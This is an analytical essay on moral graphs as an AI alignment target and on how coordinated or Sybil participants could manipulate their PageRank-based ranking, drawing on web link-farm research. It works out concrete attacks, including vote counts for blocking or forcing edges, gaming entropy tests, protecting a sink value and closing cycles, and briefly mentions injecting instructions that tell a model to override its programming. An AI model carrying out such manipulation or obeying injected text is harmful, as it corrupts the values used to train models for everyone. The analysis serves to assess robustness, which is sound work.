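# Collusion Resistance of Moral Graphs and Other Graph-Based Rankings of Values

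## What is a moral graph, and how does it rank values?

A moral graph is a directed graph of human values. Each node is a short written statement of one value, and an arrow from value A to value B means that people judged B wiser than A in a stated context. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed the moral graph in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* as an "alignment target", their term for a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training an AI model. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit, produced the work with funding from OpenAI.

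Companies that train language models have to decide how a model should answer when users disagree about what a good answer is. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In another, constitutional AI, the model judges its own answers against a short list of written principles. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the first method relies on the opinions of a small hired group, and that the principles in the second are too vague to determine which one applies in a given case. They want a large public to supply guidance detailed enough to shape a single reply. They do not want to choose values by counting votes, because that would select the most popular value, which they call choosing "the fat middle of wisdom".

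A ranking rule therefore selects the winning values from the graph. In one training scheme that Klingefjord and colleagues sketch, the developer identifies the context of a conversation, looks up the top-ranked value for that context and rewards replies that follow it. Anyone who can move a value to the top can change how the model answers everyone in that context, which gives people a motive to manipulate the graph.

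### Values, contexts and wisdom edges

Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes. A values card lists what a person attends to when choosing by a particular value, along with a title and a one-line summary. Two people who both say they value honesty can compare their cards to see whether they mean the same thing.

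In one scenario from the institute's trial, a parent asks ChatGPT how to make a ten-year-old son behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. One card in this part of the graph, "Inspiring Discipline", lists role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. Another, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when a person's eyes light up with interest, and opportunities to guide that person towards their passions. Participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser in the context "When motivation is an issue", so the graph has an arrow, called a wisdom edge, from the discipline card to the curiosity card. A language model writes the context attached to each edge, a short phrase, from the scenario.

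A person considers one value wiser than another in a context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need to choose by the second there. The wiser value may clarify what the other was really about, or balance it against something else that matters. In the parenting case, both cards aim at achievement, and participants judged curiosity the better way to get there. They drew no edge between "Igniting Curiosity" and a value about fostering a healthy family environment. Someone who moves between those two has started to care about a different good, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus.

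### From interview to values card

Moral Graph Elicitation, the procedure for building the graph, starts with an interview by a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the trial. A participant picks a scenario and writes what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People tend to start with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks what good thing the rule is meant to protect, when they last lived by it, or whom they admire for it and what that person would pay attention to. When it has enough material, it drafts a card, which the participant can edit. In the trial, 97% of participants got a card.

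The model writes the card, and it can leave out something the participant insisted on. Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in which a participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant replied three times that this should apply only to Christians, but the chatbot ended the interview without offering a revised card.

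Before the participant sees a draft card, the system checks it for duplicates. It searches a pool of existing cards for those closest to the new one in embedding space, a numerical representation in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. A language model then checks whether any of these cards expresses the same value. If so, the participant sees the older card and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool and becomes a node. The institute later asked participants about these mergers, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

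Participants also look over six cards, some from other scenarios, and select those they think are wise to apply in their own scenario. Each selection is a direct vote for a single value and creates no edges.

### From story to wisdom edge

Edges come from participants' judgments of short stories. A language model groups cards that might be wiser and less wise versions of one another. For a pair of cards, it identifies what both values are about, what moving from one to the other clarifies, and how the items on the first card change as a result. It then writes a short first-person story told by someone who made that move. In the story for the parenting pair, the narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted, then talked with a friend about astronomy and found that reading about it for hours took no discipline. Each participant reads the three stories closest in theme to their own card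 and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in each became wiser.

Voters see the two cards with a story that the model wrote to make the move from one to the other look plausible, and they can vote only on pairs that have a story. Klingefjord and colleagues list this susceptibility to model bias as a limitation of the method. They suggest that real transitions from users' own conversations might one day replace the generated stories.

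Their rule for accepting an edge takes one line: a majority of participants must agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the trial report of October 2023, has a stricter version. If a substantial minority thinks the edge should run the opposite way, the institute drops it. The institute also drops edges whose answers scatter widely, even where few people oppose the direction. The trial report lists four possible answers (a gain in wisdom, a loss, an unrelated or parallel concern, unsure) where the later paper lists three, and it measures the scatter by entropy. In the standard definition, if $p_i$ is the share of voters who gave answer $i$, the entropy is

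$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 2 bits when all four answers are equally common. Suppose twenty people vote on a story for each of two edges. If sixteen see a gain on the first edge, one a loss, one an unrelated concern and two are unsure, the entropy is about 1.02 bits. If eleven see a gain on the second, nobody a loss, four an unrelated concern and five are unsure, it is about 1.44 bits. The second edge could therefore fail the test when the first passes, even though a majority saw a gain and nobody saw a loss.

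The institute does not state how much entropy is too much or how large a minority counts as substantial. Its report mentions three tests but describes only two, and refers readers to the project's code for the details. So neither document gives a number for how many votes it takes to create or block an edge.

### The 2023 trial

The institute ran the process with 500 Americans, recruited through the survey platform Prolific to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the parenting question, a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, or a request to describe the weapons the January 6th rioters used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

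The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 edges. It contained one small cycle, in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it and following the arrows leads back to the start. A cycle has no wisest value, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored this one's edges when they aggregated the graph.

The trial report instead lists 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, two of which the institute dropped because participants disagreed about the direction. Neither document explains how 71 candidates in October 2023 became 100 edges in the paper of March 2024. Each edge belongs to a context, so the two documents may count differently when the same pair of values appears in several contexts, but this is a guess.

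The trial collected few votes per edge. With 500 participants and three stories each, it gathered at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 edges. The average is lower if some judgements went to pairs that never became edges. These figures are calculated from the published totals, and individual edges may have had many more or many fewer votes.

The Meaning Alignment Institute presents the agreement across party lines as the trial's most striking result. It searched its data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values and both then judged a third value wiser than their own, and found many. The acceptance rule did not favour such cases, since an edge with a clear majority counts the same whether its supporters come from both parties or from one. The institute considered bridging, which gives more weight to items approved by people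 who usually disagree, but decided it was unnecessary for the graph.

### How PageRank picks the winners

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank to find the winning values for each context. Lawrence Page, Sergey Brin and two co-authors devised this algorithm in the 1990s to rank web pages. Wolfram's *PageRankCentrality*, a software reference page, explains the score as the likelihood that a person who follows links at random arrives at a particular page. On a moral graph, the random walker moves between values instead. With probability $d$, the follow probability, the walker follows one of the outgoing wisdom edges, all equally likely, to a wiser value. With probability $1-d$, the walker restarts at a random node. The usual choice for $d$ is 0.85.

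Some values have no outgoing edge, because voters have judged nothing wiser. Such a node is a sink, and the walker needs a rule for leaving it. A common convention sends the walker from a sink to a random node. For a graph of $N$ values the score of value $v$ is then

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\left(\sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{\mathrm{out}(u)} + \sum_{s} \frac{PR(s)}{N}\right)$$

where the first sum runs over the values $u$ with an edge to $v$, $\mathrm{out}(u)$ is the number of edges that leave $u$, and the second sum runs over the sinks.

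A small example graph has four values, A, B, C and D, and three edges: from A to C, from B to C, and from C to D. No edge leads to A or B, so each gets only the amount $b$ that every node receives from restarts and from the sink. C gets $b$ plus 0.85 of the scores of A and B, which makes $b + 0.85 \times 2b = 2.7b$. C passes 0.85 of its score along its only outgoing edge, so D gets $b + 0.85 \times 2.7b = 3.295b$. The four scores add up to 1, so $7.995b = 1$ and $b$ is about 0.125.

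| Value | Incoming edges | Score in units of $b$ | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| C | 2 | 2.7 | 0.338 |
| D | 1 | 3.295 | 0.412 |

PageRank ranks D above C, even though C has two incoming edges and D has only one. A value's PageRank score depends on the scores of the values that point to it, and D's edge comes from a value with a high score.

The margin depends on the convention for sinks. If the walker instead stayed on a sink until the next restart, D would score 0.824 and C 0.101. Klingefjord and colleagues give neither their follow probability nor their treatment of sinks. The convention directly affects the scores of the winning nodes in a moral graph, because the wisest value on a branch is almost by definition a sink, though it might be a technicality on the web.

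### Why judgements should build on one another

D's win in the example is the result Klingefjord and colleagues want from the rule. If one participant judges C wiser than A and another judges D wiser than C, the first judgement also counts indirectly in favour of D. A tally of votes for single values would lose that information. They compare such a tally to filling an unusual job by asking everybody in the world to vote for a candidate, and their rule to asking everybody for the best person they know and then following the referrals.

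The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the design post of August 2023, argues for this with an example of three people. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect vouched for Betty's judgement in this part of the graph, so it seems reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. The institute saw a drawback in following such chains, because each step takes the ranking further from what people voted for themselves. The post therefore proposed an adjustable limit on how far to follow them.

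The argument fits a referral network better than it fits the trial. In the argument, Betty's opinion carries weight because she holds the value that she ranks below Carla's. Trial participants judged stories about values that other people had articulated, and they did not have to hold those values themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a strength, because participants were able to assess moral reasoning they had not lived through. But it means the people who created the edge from Betty's value to Carla's may be strangers to Betty and Carla, and Alice never vouched for them.

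PageRank also assumes that wisdom judgements are transitive, so that someone who accepts C over A and D over C would accept D over A. Klingefjord and colleagues write that this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research. Their evidence comes from a question at the end of the trial, when participants saw their own value between two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Most participants (89%) thought their value's position was fair. This suggests that people don't mind being outranked by a neighbour, but the question did not cover values three or four edges away, and PageRank adds up support over chains of any length.

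The best evidence for the rule's benefits concerns one value in the abortion scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether experts' values rise in the ranking without anyone identifying the experts beforehand, using relevant life experience as a proxy for expertise. A language model found 60 interviews in which participants mentioned having or considering an abortion. These interviews produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the 60. The researchers then tracked its position as they added edges from more participants. The value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly under direct votes.

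This is encouraging for the method, but 22% of 60 conversations is only about 13, and one value in one scenario could have risen by luck. PageRank also doesn't take participants' life experience into account. It ranks a value highly if it lies at the end of well-supported chains, and it would have ranked "Informed Autonomy" just as highly if people with no experience of the subject had built those chains.

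### Moral graphs since the trial

When the 2024 paper appeared, its authors were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, promised a fine-tuned model, an open dataset and an academic paper within roughly four to six months. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated *Research Applications* lists a large synthetic moral graph for tuning an open-source model as funded and in progress.

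The Meaning Alignment Institute has since moved to a broader programme. In July 2025 its post *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced research on aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them. The December paper *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents Moral Graph Elicitation as an early example of such work and repeats the central idea that graph algorithms can identify a group's wisest values. *Model Integrity and Character*, a post from February 2026, argues for a different instrument, the long constitution in which the AI company Anthropic describes the character of its model Claude. No title in the institute's list of posts, which runs from August 2023 to February 2026, announces a second public trial or a finished model, and the 2023 graph remains the best documented one.

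### Collusion and Sybil attacks

Klingefjord and colleagues designed the trial for well-meaning participants and left the problem of sophisticated bad actors to later work. Such actors could attack a moral graph through collusion, a Sybil attack, or both.

Distinct participants collude when they coordinate to move the result towards an outcome they chose. The colluders are real people, each entitled to take part, who agree beforehand what to tell the chatbot and how to vote on the stories.

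In a Sybil attack, one actor operates many false identities. To attack a moral graph this way, the actor would complete many interviews under different names, or have a program do so, and vote under each name.

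## How do link farms raise a page's PageRank?

Web spammers were attacking PageRank on a large scale years before anyone used it to rank values. Their usual tool is the link farm, a set of pages they create or recruit to raise the score of one target page. The other pages in the farm, called boosters, pass score to the target.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) models what a web spammer can do. The spammer can create any number of new pages and change the outgoing links of every page they own for free, and can take over existing pages by spending money or effort. New pages are nearly free in practice. A domain name and an internet address cost money, but as Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* explains, one purchase can serve many sites and pages, and spammers who use free blog hosting avoid that expense.

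Spammers have much less control over links from other people's pages. They can plant some, for instance on an open bulletin board, but they can't choose the hosting page's score.

### The score of a target with boosters

Let $a$ be the follow probability, often written $d$ or $c$, and let $r$ be the base share, the small score that every page receives from restarts and from sinks. A target has $k$ boosters. Each booster links only to the target, and the target links back to all the boosters and to nothing else. An amount $L$ of score also flows into the target along links from outside the farm. If the target's score is $t$ and each booster's score is $b$, then

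$$b = r + \frac{a\,t}{k}, \qquad t = r + L + a\,k\,b$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives $t = r + L + akr + a^2t$, and therefore

$$t = \frac{L + r(1 + ak)}{1 - a^2}$$

At $a = 0.85$ the denominator is 0.2775, so the farm multiplies the numerator by about 3.6. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) proves the same formula in different notation.

The multiplier comes from the target's links back to the boosters. A walker on the target steps to a booster with probability $a$ and then back to the target with probability $a$, so it returns in two steps with probability $a^2$. Each arrival at the target therefore leads to $1/(1-a^2)$ visits on average before the walker restarts.

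If the ranking rule counts links from a page to itself, the target can raise its score further by linking only to itself instead of back to the boosters. The walker then returns to the target with probability $a$ after a single step, so the denominator becomes $1-a$ and the multiplier rises to about 6.7.

If the target is a sink, the multiplier depends on the convention for sinks. If the walker jumps from the sink to a random page, it will almost never land in the farm when the web is large, so the multiplier is about 1. If the walker stays put until the next restart, the sink is equivalent to a page with a self-loop, and the multiplier is again about 6.7.

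In a web of a million pages with no other sinks, multiplying every score by a million makes the average score 1 and the base share 0.15. Suppose the target receives 0.85 from outside the farm. Without the farm, it has an average score, as long as a walker who follows its links rarely returns. With 100 boosters, the numerator is $0.85 + 0.15 \times (1 + 85) = 13.75$. Dividing by 0.2775 gives a score of about 49.5, almost fifty times the average.

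| Where the target's score goes | No boosters | 1 booster | 100 boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the farm, or to a random page | 1.00 | 1.13 | 13.75 |
| Back to the boosters | n/a | 4.06 | 49.5 |
| Into a self-loop | 6.67 | 7.52 | 91.7 |

### Restart gain and cycle gain

Two separate effects produce these scores. The restart gain increases from left to right along a row, as pages are added. Every new page automatically receives a base share of restart score, and a booster forwards 85% of its share to the target. The cycle gain increases down a column, where the number of pages stays the same but the target's links bring the walker back more often before it restarts. This gain comes from score trapped in a loop.

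An exact formula separates the two. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *On the α-Sensitivity of Nash Equilibria in PageRank-Based Network Reputation Games*, use a result that they credit to Hopcroft and Sheldon. On a web of $N$ pages without sinks, the PageRank of page $v$ is

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-a}{N} \cdot \frac{\sum_u \phi_u}{1 - \rho}$$

Here $\phi_u$ is the chance that a walker starting at page $u$ reaches $v$ before it restarts (for $v$ itself this is 1), and $\rho$ is the chance that a walker leaving $v$ returns to $v$ before it restarts. Each new booster adds a term to the sum, worth $a$ if the booster links only to $v$. The outgoing links of $v$ affect only $\rho$, not the sum, because the walker follows them only after it has reached $v$.

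Without self-loops, $\rho$ is at most $a^2$, which limits the cycle gain's multiplier to 3.6. With self-loops, $\rho$ is at most $a$, and the limit is 6.7. These limits hold however many pages the spammer owns, but the restart gain has no such limit. In the numerical case, each extra booster adds about 0.13 to the target's score if that score leaves the farm, and about 0.46 if the target links back.

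The cycle gain also takes far fewer extra pages than the restart gain. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) reports, citing earlier work on manipulating PageRank, that a page can often raise its score by a factor of 3 to 4 if it and one other page link only to each other, so a single false identity is enough. The table shows a similar gain, with one booster adding only 0.13 through restarts and the links back then raising the score from 1.13 to 4.06. *Manipulability of PageRank under Sybil Strategies* (Cheng and Friedman, 2006) measures how much a target's score rises when its owner makes the best use of false identities. According to *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* (Du, Shi and Zhao, 2007), Cheng and Friedman defined PageRank in an unusual way, but their proof carries over easily to the standard definition.

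The cycle matters even more for a page that is already popular. If the target in the numerical example received 50 from outside instead of 0.85, 100 boosters would increase the score reaching it by only about a quarter, but the links back would still multiply the total by 3.6.

The gain from restarts can also occur without a cycle. Farach-Colton and colleagues replace a single link from page $u$ to page $v$ with many two-step paths, each through a different new page. A walker that never restarted would visit $v$ about as often as before. With restarts at random pages, each new page receives a base share of the score and passes most of it to $v$, so the score of $v$ rises almost without limit.

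Because of this difference, removing one gain may not remove the other. Hopcroft and Sheldon's proposal scores a page by how quickly the walker first reaches it, which removes the cycle gain but not the restart gain. If the walker restarts only at trusted seeds, new pages get no base share, but any score that reaches a loop can still circulate in it.

Recruiting an existing page adds more to the target's score than creating a new one. The recruited page's owner can pass the target both the page's base share and any score it already gets from other people's links.

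### The best farm, and how to disguise it

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina found that the target gets the highest possible score when every booster links only to the target, the target links only to boosters, and all links from outside the farm lead to the target. The target can link back to any number of boosters, as long as it links to at least one, because the walker returns from each of them with the same probability.

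Their proof wrongly treats the score arriving from outside as fixed, as Du and colleagues showed. The amount depends partly on how many links the spammer plants on an outside page. If that page also links to ordinary pages, a walker leaving it is more likely to enter the farm when more of its links lead there. In a counterexample with six pages, the supposedly best farm gives the target a score of 0.4223, and adding a link from the outside page to one of the boosters raises the score to 0.4245. Under fairly mild assumptions, Du and colleagues conclude that the spammer should plant links to every booster as well as to the target. Their design for the farm's own pages is the same as Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's, and they add that a target allowed to link to itself should link only to itself.

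The correction is small, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. Their results on disguise matter more in practice, because a perfect farm's link pattern is conspicuous. They find that if the target has to link to at least one ordinary page to look respectable, it should also link back to all of its boosters, so that as little of its score as possible passes through the outside link. With one outside link and links back to 100 boosters, the return probability falls only from 0.7225 to about 0.715, and the multiplier from 3.60 to 3.51. If the target linked back to only one booster, the multiplier would be about 1.57. A spammer with plenty of boosters can therefore hide the cycle while losing almost none of the multiplier.

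### Alliances between farms

In the graphs that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina study, a page cannot link to itself, so a lone target has to send its score through its boosters to get it back. Two spammers can avoid this by having their targets link only to each other. If both farms have $k$ boosters and no inflow from outside, the two targets have equal scores, and each satisfies $t = r(1+ak) + at$, the equation for a page with a self-loop. With 100 boosters per farm, a target scores about $46.5/N$ alone and $86/N$ in the alliance.

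The two farms have the same total score whether they operate separately or in an alliance. A separate farm leaves part of its score on boosters, whose ranking doesn't matter to the owner. In the alliance, each booster keeps only its base share and the rest goes to the targets. Sharing boosters doesn't have this effect. If every booster links to both targets, each target gets the average of the scores the two targets would have had separately, so the larger farm's target scores lower than it would alone.

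In larger alliances, some farms can gain more than others, and some can lose. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms, with 1,000 boosters in the smallest, 2,000 in the next and so on up to 10,000. If every target links to every other target, all ten owners gain, and the smallest farm gains most. According to their formulas, its target's PageRank rises from about $460/N$ to about $4{,}150/N$, while that of the largest farm's target rises from about $4{,}600/N$ to about $5{,}200/N$. If the targets form a ring instead, the largest farm's target gets only about $4{,}320/N$, less than it had alone. Its owner might then leave, or charge the others for staying.

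The arrangement of links among the targets can also favour particular members. For four farms with 100 boosters each, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina computed the scores under all 1,606 arrangements in which every target can be reached from every other. The four targets' scores always sum to $344/N$, but a single target's score ranges from about $32/N$ to $165/N$. If the members agree, they can therefore give one target nearly half the total.

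### What a group can gain without new pages

A group of existing pages can also collude by linking to one another, without creating anything. Suppose the group has $M$ pages with a combined score $X$, receives $I$ from outside, and keeps a share $s$ of its outgoing score inside the group. Then $X = Mr + I + asX$. The most the members can do with their links is to set $s$ to 1, which gives

$$X = \frac{Mr + I}{1-a}$$

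The group then holds at most $1/(1-a)$ times what restarts and outside links bring it, or about 6.7 times at the usual setting.

Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2004) proved in *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion* that collusion multiplies a group's earlier score by less than $2/(1-a)$, or about 13. The factor is close to 6.7 for a group that makes up a small part of the web. In the attack they studied, pages with neighbouring positions in the ranking drop all their existing links, and each page then links to the pages just above and below it.

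This limit applies to the combined score of a fixed set of pages. One page can still overtake its rivals, because a group can concentrate its score on one member and add new pages to collect restart score. In the numerical case, the target page's score rose almost fiftyfold.

Groups that already attract a large share of the web's links gain much less. Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López (2005), in *Pagerank Increase under Different Collusion Topologies*, derived a tighter estimate that takes this into account. Let $p$ be the share of outside pages' links that lead into the group, with high-scoring pages counting for more. If the members' own links originally led into the group at the same rate, then keeping every link inside multiplies the group's score by

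$$\frac{1}{1 - a + ap}$$

The factor falls from 6.3 at $p = 1\%$ to 4.3 at 10% and 1.7 at 50%. A walker that leaves a very prominent group soon returns anyway, so the members gain less by keeping it there.

They tested this on an artificial web of roughly 106,000 pages. They sorted the pages by PageRank into ten bands, each with a tenth of the total score. They then picked a group of 100 random pages from each band (the top band had only 50) and made every page in a group link to every other. The pages kept their old links, since removing them would be easy to detect. All the pages in the lowest band's group moved into the top 10% of the ranking, while groups from the higher bands gained much less. In the lowest band, adding just 30% of the possible links was enough to multiply the score by five.

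Their second experiment used real data, a 2004 crawl of 16 million pages from Spanish websites, which they condensed to 310,486 sites with about three million links between them. They chose 242 reputable sites from the directory of an agency that certifies quality to act as the colluders, and recomputed the ranking with different links among them. Position 0 is the bottom of the ranking and 1 is the top.

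| Links among the 242 sites | Average position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Existing links only | 0.77 |
| Plus a central site that lists all of them | 0.82 |
| Plus a ring | 0.93 |
| Plus a star | 0.96 |
| Every site linked to every other | 0.99 |

With every site linked to every other, the average position improved from about 71,000th to about 3,000th. The colluders created no new sites, so almost all of the improvement was cycle gain. Even when each site linked to only 5% of the others, roughly ten sites, the average position was 0.985, better than with a ring or a star. A sparse pattern of mutual links, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary links between friendly sites, can therefore bring a group most of the available improvement in rank. The experiment simulated changes to a snapshot of the web, so it can't show how a search engine with other signals and staff to catch spammers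 would have responded.

### Detecting the two gains

Search engines can look for each gain separately. To find restart gain, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina compute PageRank twice, the second time with restarts only at pages known to be honest, and measure the fraction of each page's score that disappears. A target whose score comes mostly from the base shares of its boosters loses nearly all of it. On an index of 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista compiled in August 2003, their method picked out about 25,000 sites, roughly 95% of which were targets of very large farms. They intended the method only for the largest farms, and the 95% figure does not account for farms that the method missed.

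Zhang and colleagues look for cycle gain instead. They divide a group's total PageRank by the amount that comes in from outside, and treat the group as colluding if the ratio is close to $1/(1-a)$. This catches disguised farms with irregular shapes, which a search for suspiciously regular link patterns would miss. But the ratio depends only on how the pages link to one another, so a circle of bloggers who often cite each other because they like each other's work can have the same ratio as a spam alliance.

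## What can colluding participants control in a moral graph?

A participant whose card becomes a node in a moral graph has no more say over the wisdom edges leaving that node than anyone else who votes on them. A web spammer, by contrast, decides where the links on their own pages go.

Colluding participants can't simply add an edge to a moral graph, because a language model has to propose the comparison and voters have to accept it. But they can vote for an edge that starts at a rival value, whereas a web spammer would have to take over a rival's page to add a link from it. They can also vote down edges that honest participants support, while a spammer can't delete other people's links.

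*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who give feedback for training a model may have reasons to misreport once they understand how the developer combines their answers. Participants in a moral graph could understand the method well because the Meaning Alignment Institute published its code, data and a browsable version of the graph so that outsiders could audit the process. A coalition could use the same material to plan an attack.

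### Submitting cards and choosing comparisons

Participants can easily add a card to the graph, but a new card starts with no edges. A web spammer can connect a new page to the target with one link, while each booster card in a moral graph needs its own story and its own successful vote. A farm of 100 boosters would need 100 accepted edges, as many as the whole trial produced. The boosters would also have to differ enough in meaning to survive deduplication.

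Early participants have a small advantage because deduplication keeps the older of two matching cards, so whoever submits a value first sets its wording. A coalition that joins on the first day could write cards that later participants are asked to accept as their own. The coalition would have little room to slant those cards, since two cards should merge only if they direct a person's attention to exactly the same things.

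Participants can also hide instructions to the model in what they write. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the example of an answer that tells a summarising model to override its programming. In a moral graph, a chatbot first rewrites the answer into a card, so the instruction would reach the model that pairs values and writes the stories only if it survived the rewriting.

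Colluders have more influence over which stories they see, because the system picks those closest to each participant's card. Klingefjord and colleagues computed a card's position in embedding space from its list of things to attend to and ignored the title and summary. Colluders who want to vote on stories about a particular value therefore only need to give the chatbot material for a list similar to that value's. It helps them if their cards merge into one, because they should then see much the same stories.

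Colluders can concentrate their votes if they all see the same stories. Ten colluders who vote on the same three stories give each of those edges ten votes. If the system instead assigned their stories at random from 100 possible edges, their 30 votes would give each edge an average of 0.3 votes, which would remove this advantage.

Colluding participants can also influence the direct votes for single cards. The system picked the six cards it displayed from the 12 with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest, again favouring those similar to the participant's own. Early votes from a coalition would therefore get its card shown more often. These votes were not used in the PageRank scores, although the Meaning Alignment Institute had planned in its design post to use them together with the edges.

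### Voting edges in and voting them down

The number of colluders needed to change an edge depends on how many honest votes it receives. The trial collected an estimated average of at most 15 votes for each of its 100 edges, and dividing the votes by context lowers that average. If the count of 100 treats a pair of values judged in two contexts as one edge, each context averaged at most seven or eight votes for that pair.

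A larger trial would not necessarily raise the average. The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted its next graph to cover 100 scenarios instead of three. At the trial's rate of about 33 edges per scenario, that graph would have about 3,300 edges, and keeping the average at 15 would require about 16,700 participants.

Under a simple majority rule, blocking an edge takes about as many votes as creating one. A coalition needs 15 votes to block an edge that all 15 honest voters see as a gain in wisdom, and 16 to create one that they all see as a loss. Blocking takes far fewer votes under the stricter rule in the trial report, which drops an edge when a substantial minority thinks it should run the opposite way.

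Suppose the rule drops an edge once a share $q$ of its voters, with $q$ below one half, vote for the opposite direction. If $n$ honest voters all support the edge, a coalition of $k$ people can block it when

$$k \ge \frac{q}{1-q}\,n$$

If all $n$ honest voters oppose the edge, the coalition can create it only when

$$k > \frac{1-q}{q}\,n$$

The institute gives no threshold, so the table tries three, with 15 honest voters in each case.

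| Rule | Votes to block an edge that all 15 support | Votes to create an edge that all 15 oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 15 | 16 |
| Dropped if a third vote for the opposite direction | 8 | 31 |
| Dropped if a quarter do | 5 | 46 |
| Dropped if a fifth do | 4 | 61 |

With a threshold of a quarter, five people can block an edge that 15 others all support. The attack would take each of them about 15 minutes, or about 75 minutes in total. If they all saw the same three stories, they could block three such edges.

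Honest voters will rarely oppose an edge unanimously, so creating one will usually take fewer votes than the last column shows. Suppose that of 15 honest voters, six see a gain, three see a loss, three see an unrelated concern and three are unsure. Four colluders are enough to give this edge a majority of ten votes out of 19, with only 16% opposed. But the answers vary widely, with an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the institute's limit were 1.44 bits, the coalition would need 13 votes to get below it.

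The coalition can also block an edge by making it fail the entropy test alone, because an edge must pass every test to enter the graph. Take an edge on which 12 of 15 honest voters see a gain and the other three answers get one vote each, for an entropy of 1.04 bits. If two colluders answer "unrelated" and two answer "unsure", the entropy rises to 1.48 bits, which would exceed the same limit even though 63% of voters still see a gain and only one sees a loss. An auditor would find it hard to tell these four votes from honest hesitation.

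The most practical attack may therefore be to defend a value the coalition already likes. PageRank favours values at the end of well-supported chains, so the coalition would want its value to remain a sink. Whenever the model generates an edge from that value to a supposedly wiser one, the colluders vote it down. They are also the most likely to see the story for that edge, because their cards are close to the value it starts from. This attack needs no false edges, and the colluders may sincerely hold the value they are protecting.

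It is harder to attack a rival value by adding an edge from it to another value, because the model first has to write a suitable story. If it does, honest voters may supply most of the votes. The institute dropped only two candidate edges because of their direction, so voters seldom disagreed strongly with the model's proposals.

### Closing a cycle

Klingefjord and colleagues' rule of ignoring the edges of a cycle removes a link farm's cycle gain as a side effect, because no chain of edges leads the walker back to the target. A target could still gain restart score from boosters if voters accepted the boosters' edges.

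A coalition could also use the rule to remove honest edges. Suppose honest voters have accepted edges from A to B and from B to C. If the coalition gets a false edge from C to A accepted, the three edges form a cycle and the ranking excludes them all, including the two honest ones. In a longer chain, one false edge would remove more honest edges.

The coalition still has to get that edge accepted. The model must write a story in which someone becomes wiser by moving from C back to A, and voters who preferred C may well reject it. Voters might have weaker opinions about two values at opposite ends of a long chain, since the trial tested transitivity only between neighbours. But the model is less likely to pair values that far apart.

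The institute has described its treatment of cycles in three ways. The 2024 paper says that the institute ignored the edges in a cycle, which would let one false edge remove honest ones. The design post proposed also erasing related votes, so a false edge would destroy even more honest input. The trial report says that the institute doesn't create edges that would form cycles. If a system applies that rule to one edge at a time, a false edge accepted early keeps out the honest edge that would later complete the cycle. Removing only the edge with the weakest support in each cycle would preserve more of the honest judgements, unless the coalition had outvoted them.

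The design post also expressed the hope that cycles would reveal manipulation. It described two groups, each claiming that its own value was wiser than the other's, so that their answers pointed in opposite directions. Two organised groups in conflict might produce such a cycle, but a single coalition doesn't need to create one. Edges from rival values into a sink cannot form a cycle, and neither can edges that the coalition has blocked. The near absence of cycles in the trial is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could manipulate such a graph unnoticed.

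### What the trial tested

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a coordinated group can manipulate a moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues call a target robust if a resourceful third party would find it hard to steer towards an arbitrary set of values. They tested something narrower, whether people who arrive with political slogans feel that the process represents them.

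The researchers had a language model rate each participant's first message from 1 to 5 for ideology, based on political slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. They then sorted the messages into three groups (not, slightly and very ideological) and compared each group's average answer to a survey question about whether the values participants had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. All three groups largely agreed that the values did, and the researchers found no correlation between ideology and the answers.

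This is good evidence that ideological participants don't feel cheated by the interview, but it doesn't measure how much anyone can influence the graph. Colluders who had placed their preferred value in the graph could also report in the survey that the result expressed what they cared about.

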